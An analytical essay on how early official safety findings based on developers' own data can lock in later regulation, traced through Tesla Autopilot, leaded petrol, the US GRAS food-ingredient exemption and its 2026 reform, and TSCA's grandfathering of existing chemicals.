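# How early safety findings based on developers' claims shape later regulation

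## What an official safety finding is and how it can bind later decisions

An official safety finding is a statement by a legislature or government agency about how safe a product is, or a decision that other people treat as such a statement. Governments have made such findings about petrol additives, food ingredients, weedkillers, medical devices, cars and, most recently, artificial intelligence. They often make them early, when nearly all the evidence comes from the company that sells the product. Some early findings may cause lock-in, meaning they make it harder to change course later. Others may lapse easily once somebody produces better evidence.

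In January 2017 the US regulator of car safety, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot system. Its investigators wrote in the *ODI Resume* (2017) that the cars' crash rate had dropped by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer, a feature that keeps the car in its lane. Tesla had supplied the data behind that figure. Two years later Quality Control Systems Corporation, a Maryland firm, rejected that figure in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

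### Four things that pass for a safety finding

Four different government acts pass for a safety finding, and they bind later officials to very different degrees.

A legislative finding is a statement of fact that legislators write into a law, usually at its start, to explain or justify the rest. Nobody has to test it against evidence before the vote, and it stays in the statute until a later legislature removes it, whatever weight judges give it. An agency determination is narrower, covering one product or class of products. Officials examine a file, apply a legal standard, and approve the product, clear it or declare it acceptable. They normally have to give reasons, which a court can examine.

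Closing an investigation commits officials to much less, since they have only decided to stop looking. When NHTSA closed its Tesla investigation, it wrote that the closing "does not constitute a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists" and reserved the right to act later. Fortune (2017) nevertheless reported that the agency had found data supporting the claim by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that Autopilot was preventing accidents, and Musk posted the 40 percent sentence the same day. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet contrasted the disclaimer with Bloomberg's word for the outcome, "vindicated". In fairness to the reporters, the investigators had put an unhedged crash figure in the same document as the disclaimer.

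Legislators who impose a new testing requirement often exempt products already on the market, which lawyers call grandfathering. Congress did this for industrial chemicals in 1976. No official has called the exempted products safe, but their makers can go on selling them without evidence of safety, and buyers may assume that somebody checked. The exemption then has much the same effect as a safety finding, but it has no author and gives no reasons that a critic could challenge.

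### Why the early evidence comes from developers

Developer evidence is data or analysis that the firm being assessed produced, paid for or selected. Independent evidence is data or analysis that outsiders produced, or that they could obtain and check in full. A company's own trial can count as independent evidence if the company releases all the data and analysis.

Independent evidence is scarce at the start for mostly practical reasons. The developer has the product before anyone else, keeps the records of its use, and is often the only party with a reason to pay for tests. In the Tesla investigation, even a regulator with real powers depended on the company for much of its evidence. NHTSA staff ran their own track tests with one Tesla and one Mercedes, but they needed Tesla's data to learn what had happened to some 43,000 of its cars on public roads. Tesla handed over crash logs in response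 to subpoenas and also supplied the mileage. Mileage is a form of exposure data, the amount of use (miles driven, patients treated) by which analysts divide harms to get a rate. A count of crashes means little without exposure data, and for many new products only the seller has it.

Early studies can also miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. If a product injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90 percent chance of recording no injury, and researchers would need roughly 30,000 users for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. A larger sample doesn't help with slow harms, because an illness that takes fifteen years to develop won't appear in a two-year study of any size. A developer can therefore run a careful study and truthfully report that it found no harm, and a legislature or agency can still make a mistake by recording that result as "safe".

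### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the classic account of this problem in 1980. He argued that early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. His best-known line, which appears in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), is "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his phrase for what happens by the time the harms are known, when "control has become costly and slow".

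Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite Collingridge's dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, much of which is about ways around it. He wanted decisions that people could correct cheaply when they turned out wrong. He therefore favored keeping several technical options open, building many small installations rather than a few huge ones, managing entrenchment, and making experts less dogmatic. The nearest legal equivalent is probably the sunset clause, which ends a rule or finding on a set date unless legislators renew it.

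The dilemma is a tendency with many exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares it with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that its strongest form does not hold. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, such as through combustion fumes or known toxic materials, and regulators did catch up with those harms. Advocates of control tended to lose the first dispute or two and then win, as the product spread and engineers found cheaper ways to clean it up. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers built in layers of protection against failures they could not fully predict. Control has been less successful where the mechanism of harm was new, where the harm depended on how people changed their behaviour, or where the technology was too diffuse to define well.

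The early regulator Collingridge describes merely lacks knowledge. A regulator that has issued a safety finding is in a slightly different position, because it already has an official answer on record when contrary evidence arrives. It is an open question whether this finding adds any delay beyond what ignorance and vested interests would have caused anyway.

The same worry now appears in AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which concerns the most capable AI systems, warns that early design and governance choices can create "enduring path dependencies". It also argues for counting modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, alongside harms already observed. National Law Review highlighted the report's "evidence dilemma", the difficulty of governing systems before there is much science about them. "Path dependence" comes from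 economics, where it has a more exact meaning than "history matters".

### Path dependence, with numbers

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David defined a path-dependent sequence as one in which remote events, including accidents, can have an important influence on the outcome. His example was the typewriter, whose keys Christopher Sholes rearranged on his early machine to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival designs soon eliminated the jamming problem, but QWERTY had still become the dominant layout by the mid-1890s.

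David attributed this to touch typing, which developed around the QWERTY keyboard. Typists' training had to match their machines, so each office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY training slightly more worthwhile. Because retraining typists was expensive and rearranging keys was cheap, manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew.

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the general model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). It depends on increasing returns, meaning that each new user gains more from an option as more people choose it. Liebowitz and Margolis reproduce a small example of his in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B becomes the better choice for everyone once there are more than thirty adopters. The figures below fit that description if A's payoff rises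 by 1, and B's by 3, for every ten adopters.

| People who have already chosen A | Next person's payoff from A | Next person's payoff from B, which nobody uses | What B would pay if all of them had chosen it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 4 | 13 |
| 100 | 20 | 4 | 34 |

Everybody in this example chooses sensibly. The first person takes A because it gives them 10 instead of 4, and each later person has a stronger reason to do the same. After a hundred adoptions they all get 20, when they could have had 34 with B. The subsidy needed to get the next person to try B has grown from 6 to 16, which is why Arthur (1989) concluded in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo this outcome.

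Here, A stands for accepting the existing finding and B for reopening the question. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) takes from Arthur four sources of increasing returns: large set-up costs, learning by use, the benefit of doing what others do, and people's wish to back the likely winner. An official who accepts an old finding benefits from most of these, because the forms exist, the staff know the procedure, and the courts and companies already work from the finding.

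A government can also give a technology its early lead. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributed the dominance of light-water reactors, which he described as generally thought inferior, largely to the US Navy's early choice of them for submarines. That choice gave them a long head start when a civilian market opened.

Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that much of this matters. They dispute David's history of the keyboard, and they show that the VHS video format, often cited as an inferior product that won, beat Betamax because buyers wanted its longer-running tapes. Their definition of an error is more useful here. They count a past choice as an error only if a better one was feasible, then or later. A choice that nobody could have improved on, given what people knew at the time, may be regrettable but was not an error. They think such errors are rare in markets, since anyone who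 sees the better option can profit by steering others towards it.

Pierson answers that the argument depends on patents, investors and competition, which are all scarce in politics. Nobody can patent a better regulation. Politicians look only a few years ahead, the rules of most institutions favour the status quo, and people in authority can use it to entrench themselves.

Pierson's reply seems right about politics, but the distinction between regret and error still holds, and it applies directly to safety findings. An agency that relied on a developer's data because it could get no other did not necessarily err, even if the product later proved dangerous. It erred if it could have demanded better data and did not, or if it kept the finding after better data existed.

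### Five routes from a finding to lock-in

A safety finding can bind later decisions most directly by shifting the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply evidence or lose without it. Before the finding, the developer may have to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use, for instance by presenting a structured argument with evidence, called a safety case. Afterwards, critics have to supply evidence that it is not safe enough.

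US administrative law formalizes part of this shift. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), a dispute over a policy change at the Federal Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, the Supreme Court declined to require a stronger justification merely because an agency had changed its policy. Ballotpedia's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* quotes the Court's exceptions: an agency must explain itself more fully when its new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or when people have come to rely heavily on the old policy. Reversing a safety finding meets the first condition almost by definition. The requirement is still modest, and the FCC won the case.

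Officials also save work by building on earlier decisions. They may approve a new product because it closely resembles an approved one, as US regulators do with many medical devices. Small differences then add up. If each product is 3 percent riskier than the one before it, the risk rises by about 80 percent after twenty steps, even though no reviewer approved an increase that large. The chain also makes mistakes harder to correct, because withdrawing the original approval casts doubt on every later approval that relied on it, directly or indirectly.

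Lawmakers can attach legal protection to a finding through preemption, in which a higher level of government's law displaces state or local rules and sometimes injury lawsuits, or through a safe harbour, which protects a firm from liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions. Either gives a firm a strong reason to defend the finding itself. Researchers can use a state with stricter rules as a comparison, and plaintiffs can often force a company to hand over documents. If legal protection removes both, fewer people are in a position to discover that the finding was wrong.

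Reliance on a finding works more slowly. Firms build plants and sign contracts, users change their habits, and by the time the risks are clear, some groups have an interest in keeping the product. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats this interest as the main obstacle to late control. David's example of the typists suggests that whichever side can change more cheaply gives way. Rewriting a rule costs less than recalling a million products, so regulators tend to change the rule to fit the products. But firms would have invested in a profitable product without any finding, so it is often hard to tell how much the official reassurance added.

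The remaining way a finding can bind later decisions is that people stop looking for contrary evidence, or cannot look for it. Once a government has declared a question settled, funders have less reason to pay for research on it, and the developer may keep its own data secret. Liebowitz and Margolis summarise a similar pattern in a 1991 model by Robin Cowan. Each trial of a technology both improves it and reduces uncertainty about it, so untried options stay doubtful and continue to be passed over. The same could happen in safety research if everyone keeps collecting the sort of data behind the original finding and nobody collects data that might contradict it. This route would be the hardest to detect because the sign of it is that a study was never done.

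### Telling lock-in from ordinary delay

To judge whether a safety finding influenced later decisions, it helps to ask whether officials, courts or firms used it, how long policy took to change after contrary evidence appeared, and what happened where nobody had made such a finding. The fact that a finding lasted does not prove its influence, since a correct finding ought to last.

Evidence that a safety finding was used can be found in later rules, approvals, court filings and company statements. A citation in a legal decision is stronger evidence than a headline, and a finding that nobody used again cannot have bound later decisions. Any delay in revising the finding should be measured from when regulators had independent evidence they could have acted on, which may be years after the first suspicion. If secrecy prevented anyone from producing that evidence, the measurement has no starting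 point, and a bad finding can look harmless. The finding's effect can also be checked by comparison, which might be with another country, a similar product, or an earlier period at the same agency. This is the most valuable check and the hardest to do well, because places that declined to make a finding usually differ in other ways too.

The comparison matters because lobbying, small agency budgets and scientific uncertainty can each cause long delays without an early finding. Companies resist restrictions on profitable products whether or not a government has called those products safe, so if lobbying explains the whole delay, regulation should be about as slow for comparable products that never had a finding. An agency with too few staff is slow at everything, including hazards that nobody disputes. Delay may be the right decision while studies conflict, but if scientific uncertainty is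 the cause, policy should move fairly soon after the studies stop conflicting.

These explanations are hard to separate from lock-in. *Social Control of Technological Risks* draws on an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that political pressure leads officials managing fisheries and similar resources to resolve uncertainty optimistically, in favour of more exploitation. If the same is true of products, lobbying may have produced the favourable finding, which then helps the company lobby again. In that case, nobody can tell how much of the delay came from the lobbying and how much from the finding. A good comparison can still show whether policy took longer to change where there was a finding than where there was none.

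## 1925 to 1958: leaded petrol and the first list of safe food ingredients

Tetraethyl lead is an oily liquid that prevents knock, the rattle a petrol engine makes when part of its fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered the effect in December 1921, and leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in February 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey then formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to market it. Alcohol also suppressed knock, and public health scientists argued that there were alternatives to lead. In *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, Kovarik describes how the industry, and General Motors above all, insisted that there were none.

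Lead was already a familiar industrial poison. In October 1924 five workers died of tetraethyl lead poisoning at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, 80 percent of the affected workers there had convulsions. Other men died at plants in Deepwater, New Jersey, and Dayton, Ohio. New York City banned leaded petrol, and the Ethyl company suspended sales on 5 May 1925. Hugh Cumming, the Surgeon General and head of the US Public Health Service, called a conference for 20 May.

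Most people at the conference accepted that the concentrated liquid was dangerous to make and mix. They disagreed about what the diluted fuel would do to drivers, garage workers and the public. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted a month earlier that the poisoning would develop insidiously, and that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before anyone recognised the danger. In the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he put the deaths so far at 11 to 15. He also complained that the Surgeon General could neither forbid the fuel nor spend money investigating it without an act of Congress, although the law fully protected foods.

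Robert Kehoe, a doctor working for the Ethyl company, replied that the fuel was too valuable to abandon on the basis of opinions. He said the companies would stop selling it if anyone could show an actual danger to the public. The delegates asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts, who would use only public money and report by January if possible.

### A blind study of 252 men

The seven experts all held university or public health posts. They had about seven months, too little time to expose people to the fuel and wait for any effects. J. P. Leake, the Public Health Service surgeon who ran the study, so looked for men who had already used leaded petrol for a year or two. He found them in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some customers still had stocks. The results appeared in the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926).

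| Group | Men | Exposure | Lead in faeces and changes in blood cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 36 | Drove on ordinary petrol | A little lead; 12 percent had "stippled" red cells, a sign of lead absorption |
| B | 77 | Drove on leaded petrol | Practically the same as A |
| C | 21 | Worked in garages or handled ordinary petrol | Slightly more lead than A and B, and more stippling |
| D | 57 | Worked in garages or handled leaded petrol | More lead and stippling than C |
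| E | 61 | Worked in plants with a known lead dust hazard | Far more lead; over 90 percent had stippled cells |

To keep the study blind, one physician took each man's work history and gave him a random number, which was all that the other examiners and the laboratory saw. Group E was a check on the method, because an examination that missed lead in those men would have been worthless. The doctors found symptoms of lead poisoning in group E but no decisive sign of it in groups B and D.

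The committee concluded in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that regulations governed its sale and use. It acknowledged that it had studied few people, and for a short time given how slowly lead poisoning can develop. It also warned that wider use might create quite different conditions, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged that Congress be asked for money to continue it.

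Those warnings were well founded. The median exposure was about two years, and the study included no women or children. Even if the fuel were poisoning 1 percent of men like the 134 in groups B and D, doctors would have had about a one in four chance of seeing no cases among them. Leaded petrol had never exceeded 5 percent of sales in either city. The study could therefore show the fuel's effects on the men who used it, but provided little evidence of what would happen in a city where nearly every car burned it.

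This evidence was independent in the sense used here, which makes the case unusual. The companies did not select the data, although an Ethyl chemist was among the advisers on how to measure lead. The 1926 conclusion is also hard to call an error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, because nobody could have run a ten-year study in seven months. The government made its mistake later, when it kept the conclusion and dropped the follow-up.

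### Kehoe's laboratory takes over

The Public Health Service drafted regulations for the states to adopt. They limited tetraethyl lead to one part in 1,260 of petrol, or about 3 millilitres in a US gallon. They also required the distributor, with the Service's advice, to choose at least 40 men who mixed the fuel, to gauge the hazard of that job. Nobody had a similar duty to monitor drivers or city residents. LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* notes that the government ignored the committee's call for more independent study.

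Kehoe took over the research. He became Ethyl's medical director and, from 1930, ran the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont funded the laboratory and could comment on its manuscripts before publication. For about three decades, the laboratory produced most of the American research on lead in people.

Kehoe's case that leaded petrol was safe had four steps:

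1. Everyone carries some lead, including people far from industry, so absorbing lead is natural.
2. The body adapts. When Kehoe's volunteers took in more lead, they excreted more, until the two roughly balanced.
3. Poisoning begins only above a threshold, which he put at about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood.
4. The public's blood lead was well below that, so leaded petrol was safe.

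The second step had experimental support, but excreting more lead doesn't prevent damage from the lead that remains in the body. The threshold was based mainly on workers with obvious symptoms, so it was a poor guide to subtler harm or to harm in children. The first step was the weakest. Kehoe found lead in Mexican villagers who lived far from any factory, but they used lead-glazed pottery. Henderson had raised a similar problem in 1925, pointing out that Kehoe's own control animals had absorbed lead.

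Kehoe's rule about evidence made these weaknesses hard to expose. Critics had to demonstrate harm before the companies would change anything, and almost nobody except Kehoe had the money to look for it. Here, the burden of proof combined with a shortage of outside research, two of the routes to lock-in described earlier.

In the late 1950s the industry asked to put more lead in petrol. The resulting report, by a committee of the U.S. Public Health Service (1959), includes technical data from Ethyl, a section on hygiene from the tetraethyl lead industry and a reprint of the 1926 regulations. The committee regretted that the Service had never done the studies requested in 1926, but it accepted the increase.

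### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to study lead pollution by accident. He had worked out the age of the Earth from lead isotopes, and to do it he had to protect his samples from lead in the air, dust and glassware. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory and began measuring how much lead the environment had contained before people added more.

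In 1963 Clair Patterson and Mitsunobu Tatsumoto reported more lead in surface seawater than in deep water, a sign that much of it had arrived recently from the air. In 1969 Patterson and two colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's snow and ice had risen about 200-fold since 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940.

His 1965 paper, *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*, applied the same reasoning to people. From the amounts of lead in rocks, soil and food, Patterson estimated that Americans' blood contained about a hundred times its natural level of lead. This put the natural level at about 0.2 micrograms per decilitre, compared with about 20 in a typical American and 80 at Kehoe's threshold. Kehoe could say that typical people were at a quarter of the dangerous level, while Patterson could say that they were most of the way from a natural level to acute poisoning.

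If lead was everywhere, comparing exposed people with ordinary ones would miss much of the harm, because the ordinary ones were contaminated too. The 1926 study had this problem. Its staff tested ten Public Health Service laboratory workers with no known exposure and found lead in every sample. They reasonably concluded that "normal" faeces contain some lead. Patterson distinguished normal levels, which are typical of the population, from natural levels, which would occur without contamination.

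In 1966 Kehoe and Patterson both testified before a Senate subcommittee under Edmund Muskie. Kehoe defended the threshold. Patterson said that health agencies were failing in their duty when they worked with industry to decide whether the public was in danger. The hearings produced no limit on lead, but they gave Congress a public record of two incompatible accounts, only one of which came from the industry's laboratory.

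### The phase-down and *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over fuel additives. By then, carmakers were planning to fit catalytic converters to clean up exhaust, and lead ruins converters. General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol, now needed unleaded petrol. In January 1973 the EPA required larger filling stations to stock it from mid-1974.

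The EPA's health case for cutting lead in the remaining petrol was harder to make. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*, a first-hand account, reports that the agency proposed the regulation on 23 February 1972, reading the Act as not requiring irrefutable evidence of harm. In its supporting document, the agency emphasised that lead disrupts the production of haem, a component of red blood cells, particularly above 40 micrograms per decilitre, half of Kehoe's threshold. Because the proposal contradicted conventional wisdom, Hanson, the official who wrote it, struggled to find scientists who would support it in public.

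In December 1973 the EPA issued a final rule cutting the average lead content of petrol in steps towards half a gram per gallon, and Ethyl sued. The Clean Air Act let the EPA control additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl argued that the agency therefore had to prove actual harm, which was close to Kehoe's rule from 1925. In January 1975 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed with Ethyl by two votes to one, but in March 1976 the full court reversed that decision by five votes to four. The majority held that endangering people means putting them at risk, and that the EPA could act on a reasoned reading of suggestive and incomplete studies, without proof of injury.

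Better data soon came from national surveys, which found that Americans' average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, while the use of lead in petrol dropped by about half. In 1985 the EPA cut the limit on lead in petrol to a tenth of a gram per gallon, and sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles ended in 1996.

### How much of the delay came from the finding

There is good evidence that officials used the 1926 finding. New York City lifted its ban after the report, a British government committee reached the same conclusion a few years later, and the 1959 committee started from the old regulations. The scientific consensus that restrained the EPA in 1972 was mostly Kehoe's work, but he could build it because the government had declared the matter provisionally settled and stopped researching it.

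Regulators issued a health-based rule about eight years after Patterson's 1965 paper, and a court upheld it three years later. This isn't especially slow for a product used by a whole country. The damaging period was the four decades before 1965, when there was hardly any independent evidence. If the early safety finding locked anything in, it did so mainly by discouraging people from looking for such evidence.

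Other explanations also fit. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* notes that researchers could not readily measure small quantities of lead until the late 1960s and early 1970s. This probably explains why nobody showed subtle harm to children sooner. It is a weaker excuse for abandoning the workers, because the 1925 methods could detect extra lead in garage employees. No federal agency had clear power over petrol's ingredients before 1970, so even someone with strong evidence would have had to persuade Congress. Once General Motors wanted unleaded fuel, part of the industry no longer had a reason to resist.

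Switzerland banned leaded petrol from 1925 to 1947. Its cars ran without the additive for those two decades, so a restriction was feasible. The ban ended under commercial pressure, which shows that such pressure could bring in leaded petrol without an early reassuring finding. West Germany passed a law limiting lead in 1971, and Japan moved to unleaded regular petrol in 1975. Since several countries acted at about the same time as the United States, shared causes such as traffic, better instruments and the politics of pollution probably explain the timing of the phase-down better than the American finding does. These causes explain less well why the US government sponsored so little research for forty years. A modest annual appropriation might have settled the safety question earlier.

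### The 1958 exemption for food ingredients

Henderson had cited food law as a model for regulating petrol. By the 1950s many people thought it was too weak for the chemicals entering processed food, because the government generally had to show that an ingredient was harmful before removing it. The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 shifted the burden of proof to producers, who now had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to a reasonable certainty, that a new additive would do no harm.

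Congress excluded substances that were "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS, from the legal definition of a food additive, so their makers need no approval. This meant FDA didn't have to demand studies of vinegar and baking powder. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (1997) sets out the legal test. Qualified experts must generally recognize that a substance is safe for its intended use, based on scientific procedures or, if people were eating it before 1958, on long common use.

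*FDA's Approach to the GRAS Provision* (Gaynor, Bonnette and colleagues, 2006) quotes an early objection from Martin Dies, a Texas congressman, who asked "who is an expert? How many would have to agree". George Larrick, who ran FDA, answered that his agency had used the phrase successfully for new drugs since 1938. He expected the exemption to be narrow and said it would cover table salt but not the synthetic emulsifiers already in many manufactured foods, unless someone proved them safe.

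FDA published its first list of safe food ingredients on 9 December 1958 and added spices, flavourings and other ingredients over the next few years. It had asked several hundred outside scientists to comment on a draft, but fewer than half replied, so their responses were weak evidence that experts generally recognized the ingredients as safe. FDA acknowledged that it was impractical to list every ingredient that qualified.

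That admission left room for companies to decide for themselves. The statute required only that experts recognize a substance as safe, and FDA did not have to agree, or even know. During the 1960s cautious manufacturers still wrote to the agency for an informal opinion. FDA often sent its answer only to the company that had asked, so rivals and critics never saw it. In 1970 it revoked all these letters. From 1972 companies could petition FDA to formally affirm that a substance was generally recognized as safe. By the 1990s such petitions typically took more than six years, and in 1997 FDA proposed replacing them with a voluntary notice, in which a company would send in its reasoning and FDA would say whether it had questions. By 2005 FDA took an average of 162 days to reply.

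On paper, the test is stricter than the one for additives. The maker needs the same quantity and quality of evidence, and must also show that the key data are public and that experts broadly agree. But a company that notifies nobody decides for itself whether its ingredient passes.

### When FDA looked again: cyclamate and hardened oils

Cyclamate, an artificial sweetener, was on the list. In October 1969 researchers reported bladder tumours in rats fed large doses of a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin. Abbott Laboratories, the main manufacturer, had paid for the study and passed the results to the government. FDA took cyclamate off the list within days. President Nixon then ordered a review of the other GRAS substances, and by 1982 an outside panel had given FDA its opinions on more than 400 of them.

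The cyclamate case is strong evidence against simple lock-in, since one developer-funded study overturned an official finding almost at once. American food law also forbade additives that cause cancer in animals, so officials had little choice once they accepted the result. That unfavourable finding has had a lasting effect. Cyclamate remains banned in the United States, although later reviews, including one by the National Academy of Sciences in 1985, concluded that the evidence did not show cyclamate itself to be a carcinogen. Once it was off the list, its makers had to prove it safe to FDA's satisfaction, and they never did.

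Manufacturers make partially hydrogenated oils by hardening liquid oils with hydrogen, which creates trans fat. In 1990 the Dutch researchers Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan showed in a controlled trial that trans fat raised harmful cholesterol and lowered the protective kind, and large studies soon linked it to heart disease. Denmark limited trans fat in 2003, and FDA required food labels to list it from 2006. In 2015 FDA determined that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer GRAS and gave most manufacturers until 2018 to stop using them.

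FDA had never listed the most common of these oils, made from soybeans and cottonseed, as safe. Manufacturers relied on their decades of use. Correction therefore took longer for the oils, which had no explicit safety finding, than for the listed sweetener, which was removed within days. The cancer rule and the amount of food containing the oils probably explain this difference better than the list does, but it is still evidence against the idea that findings are hard to change because they are written down.

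### Reform in 2026

FDA does not know how many ingredients companies have judged safe without telling it. The agency's preliminary economic analysis of its 2026 proposal, also titled *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, assumes between 1,000 and 3,000. Using the middle figure, FDA has received notices for only about 40 percent of all the ingredients companies have judged safe. It had filed 1,309 notices by March 2025 and finished with 1,215 of them. It had no questions about 961, stopped evaluating 231 at the company's request, and rejected the basis for the claim in only 23.

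FDA's proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), appeared on 11 August and is open for comment until 9 December. It would make notices mandatory, with exceptions. Bailee Henderson explains in *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* (2026) that companies could still judge a substance safe and sell it before notifying FDA or while FDA considered the notice. The duty to notify would begin about twenty months after FDA publishes a final rule, so even if FDA published the rule in mid-2027, the duty would not start until 2029.

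The proposal is more lenient toward existing products, a mild form of grandfathering. For a limited period, companies could leave out the evidence of safety and submit only a substance's identity, uses and amounts, with proof that it was already on sale. FDA could demand a full notice later. It would publish the list with a warning that it had not reviewed or agreed with the claims, but readers may miss the warning, as reporters did in the Tesla case. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), the agency intends to treat a failure to notify as one factor in choosing which substances to review. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, objects that this is not real enforcement.

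FDA officials repeated in October that they would keep the exemption from approval (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). Another law firm, AGG, expects a court challenge and points to FDA's 2016 rule, which had kept notices voluntary (*Self-GRAS No More?*).

The unfinished federal rule has already helped to stop a state bill, although no federal law had displaced the state's power to act. New York's legislature passed a bill that would have made companies report their undisclosed GRAS decisions, with the science behind them, for publication. It would also have banned three additives and, according to New York State Senate's *NY State Senate Bill 2025-S1239F* (2025), stopped defendants from citing FDA's recognition of those additives as a defence. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November. Post-Journal's *Hochul vetoes food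 additive, ingredient disclosure bill* (2026) quotes her reasons, which were the cost to the state and the important steps that the federal government was beginning to take.

### The list and the exemption

Companies have used both the list and the exemption heavily. FDA showed with cyclamate that it can act quickly on a listed substance, and most listings, such as those for salt and vinegar, have lasted because they were right. The exemption has survived for 68 years, but for ingredients sold under it without notifying FDA, delay often cannot be measured because nobody outside the company may know there is anything to study. The National Consumers League's *New Food Policy Reforms Are a Step Forward for Consumers* cites a 2010 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that FDA did not know whether companies kept up with new science on their own GRAS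 substances.

FDA's limited capacity, rather than lock-in, explains part of this. An agency that needed six years for a petition could not have examined thousands of ingredients, and voluntary notices were partly a response to that backlog. The industry's interest in an easy route to market explains another part. But Congress wrote the exemption into the definition of a food additive, so FDA can ask companies for more information and still cannot require approval for a substance that truly qualifies. Only Congress can remove that legal constraint.

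BHA, a preservative, has been on the list from the start. Since 1991, the US National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, has described it as reasonably anticipated to cause cancer in people, on the basis of animal tests. FDA asked the public for information on its safety in 2026. The European Union, by contrast, requires regulators to re-evaluate all its older food additives. Its food safety authority reassessed BHA in 2011, kept it in use and raised its acceptable daily intake. An earlier American review might well have ended the same way, so the 35-year gap does not prove that the listing was wrong, but it does show how long FDA could leave an official finding unexamined when no rule required a review.

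## 1976 to 2026: industrial chemicals already on sale

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) covers industrial chemicals, such as solvents, dyes, flame retardants and the raw materials of plastics. Earlier federal laws dealt with these chemicals mostly after they had become air or water pollution, and Congress wanted the EPA to examine them sooner. The Act excluded pesticides, food additives, drugs and medical devices. Congress passed a separate law for medical devices the same year.

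The EPA first had to find out which chemicals were in use. Companies reported what they made or imported, and the agency compiled the TSCA Inventory, a list of about 62,000 substances. In an old web page, *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals*, the EPA acknowledged that it had "grandfathered" these chemicals without considering whether they were hazardous.

### Two standards for similar chemicals

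Any chemical missing from the Inventory counted as new. At least 90 days before starting production, its maker had to send the EPA a notice describing the chemical's structure, planned uses and expected volume. The company also had to submit any safety data it already had, but it did not have to generate any. If the EPA did not act within the review period, production could begin. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2005 that only about 15 percent of these notices included health or safety tests.

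The EPA could restrict a new chemical if it "may present" an unreasonable risk, and could draw that conclusion from data on similar chemicals. To restrict an existing chemical, the agency had to find that it "will present" such a risk, which the EPA said required conclusive data on that substance. Suppose two dyes had nearly the same structure, one on sale since 1970 and the other invented in 1985. Evidence that a third, related dye caused cancer could justify limits on the 1985 dye but not on the 1970 one.

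On its page, the agency calls this problem "new chemical bias" and warns that people might take the lack of controls on older chemicals as a sign that they were safer. A manufacturer choosing between the two dyes had a reason to stay with the older one even if it was more dangerous.

### The circular rule on testing

The obvious remedy was to make companies test the old chemicals, but the Act made that difficult too:

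1. To restrict an existing chemical, the EPA needed strong evidence that it was harmful.
2. That evidence usually had to come from tests, which the maker had no duty to run.
3. To order tests, the EPA had to issue a formal rule, after finding that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk and that existing data could not settle the question.
4. If nobody had tested the chemical, the EPA had little evidence on which to base that finding.

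The EPA could require tests without evidence of risk if a chemical entered the environment in substantial quantities and the existing data were inadequate. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that, when the agency did base a testing rule on risk, it needed only a more-than-theoretical reason to suspect one and did not have to show that the risk was probable. Each rule was still slow to write and open to challenge in court. Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, count only 130 testing rules in more than 30 years.

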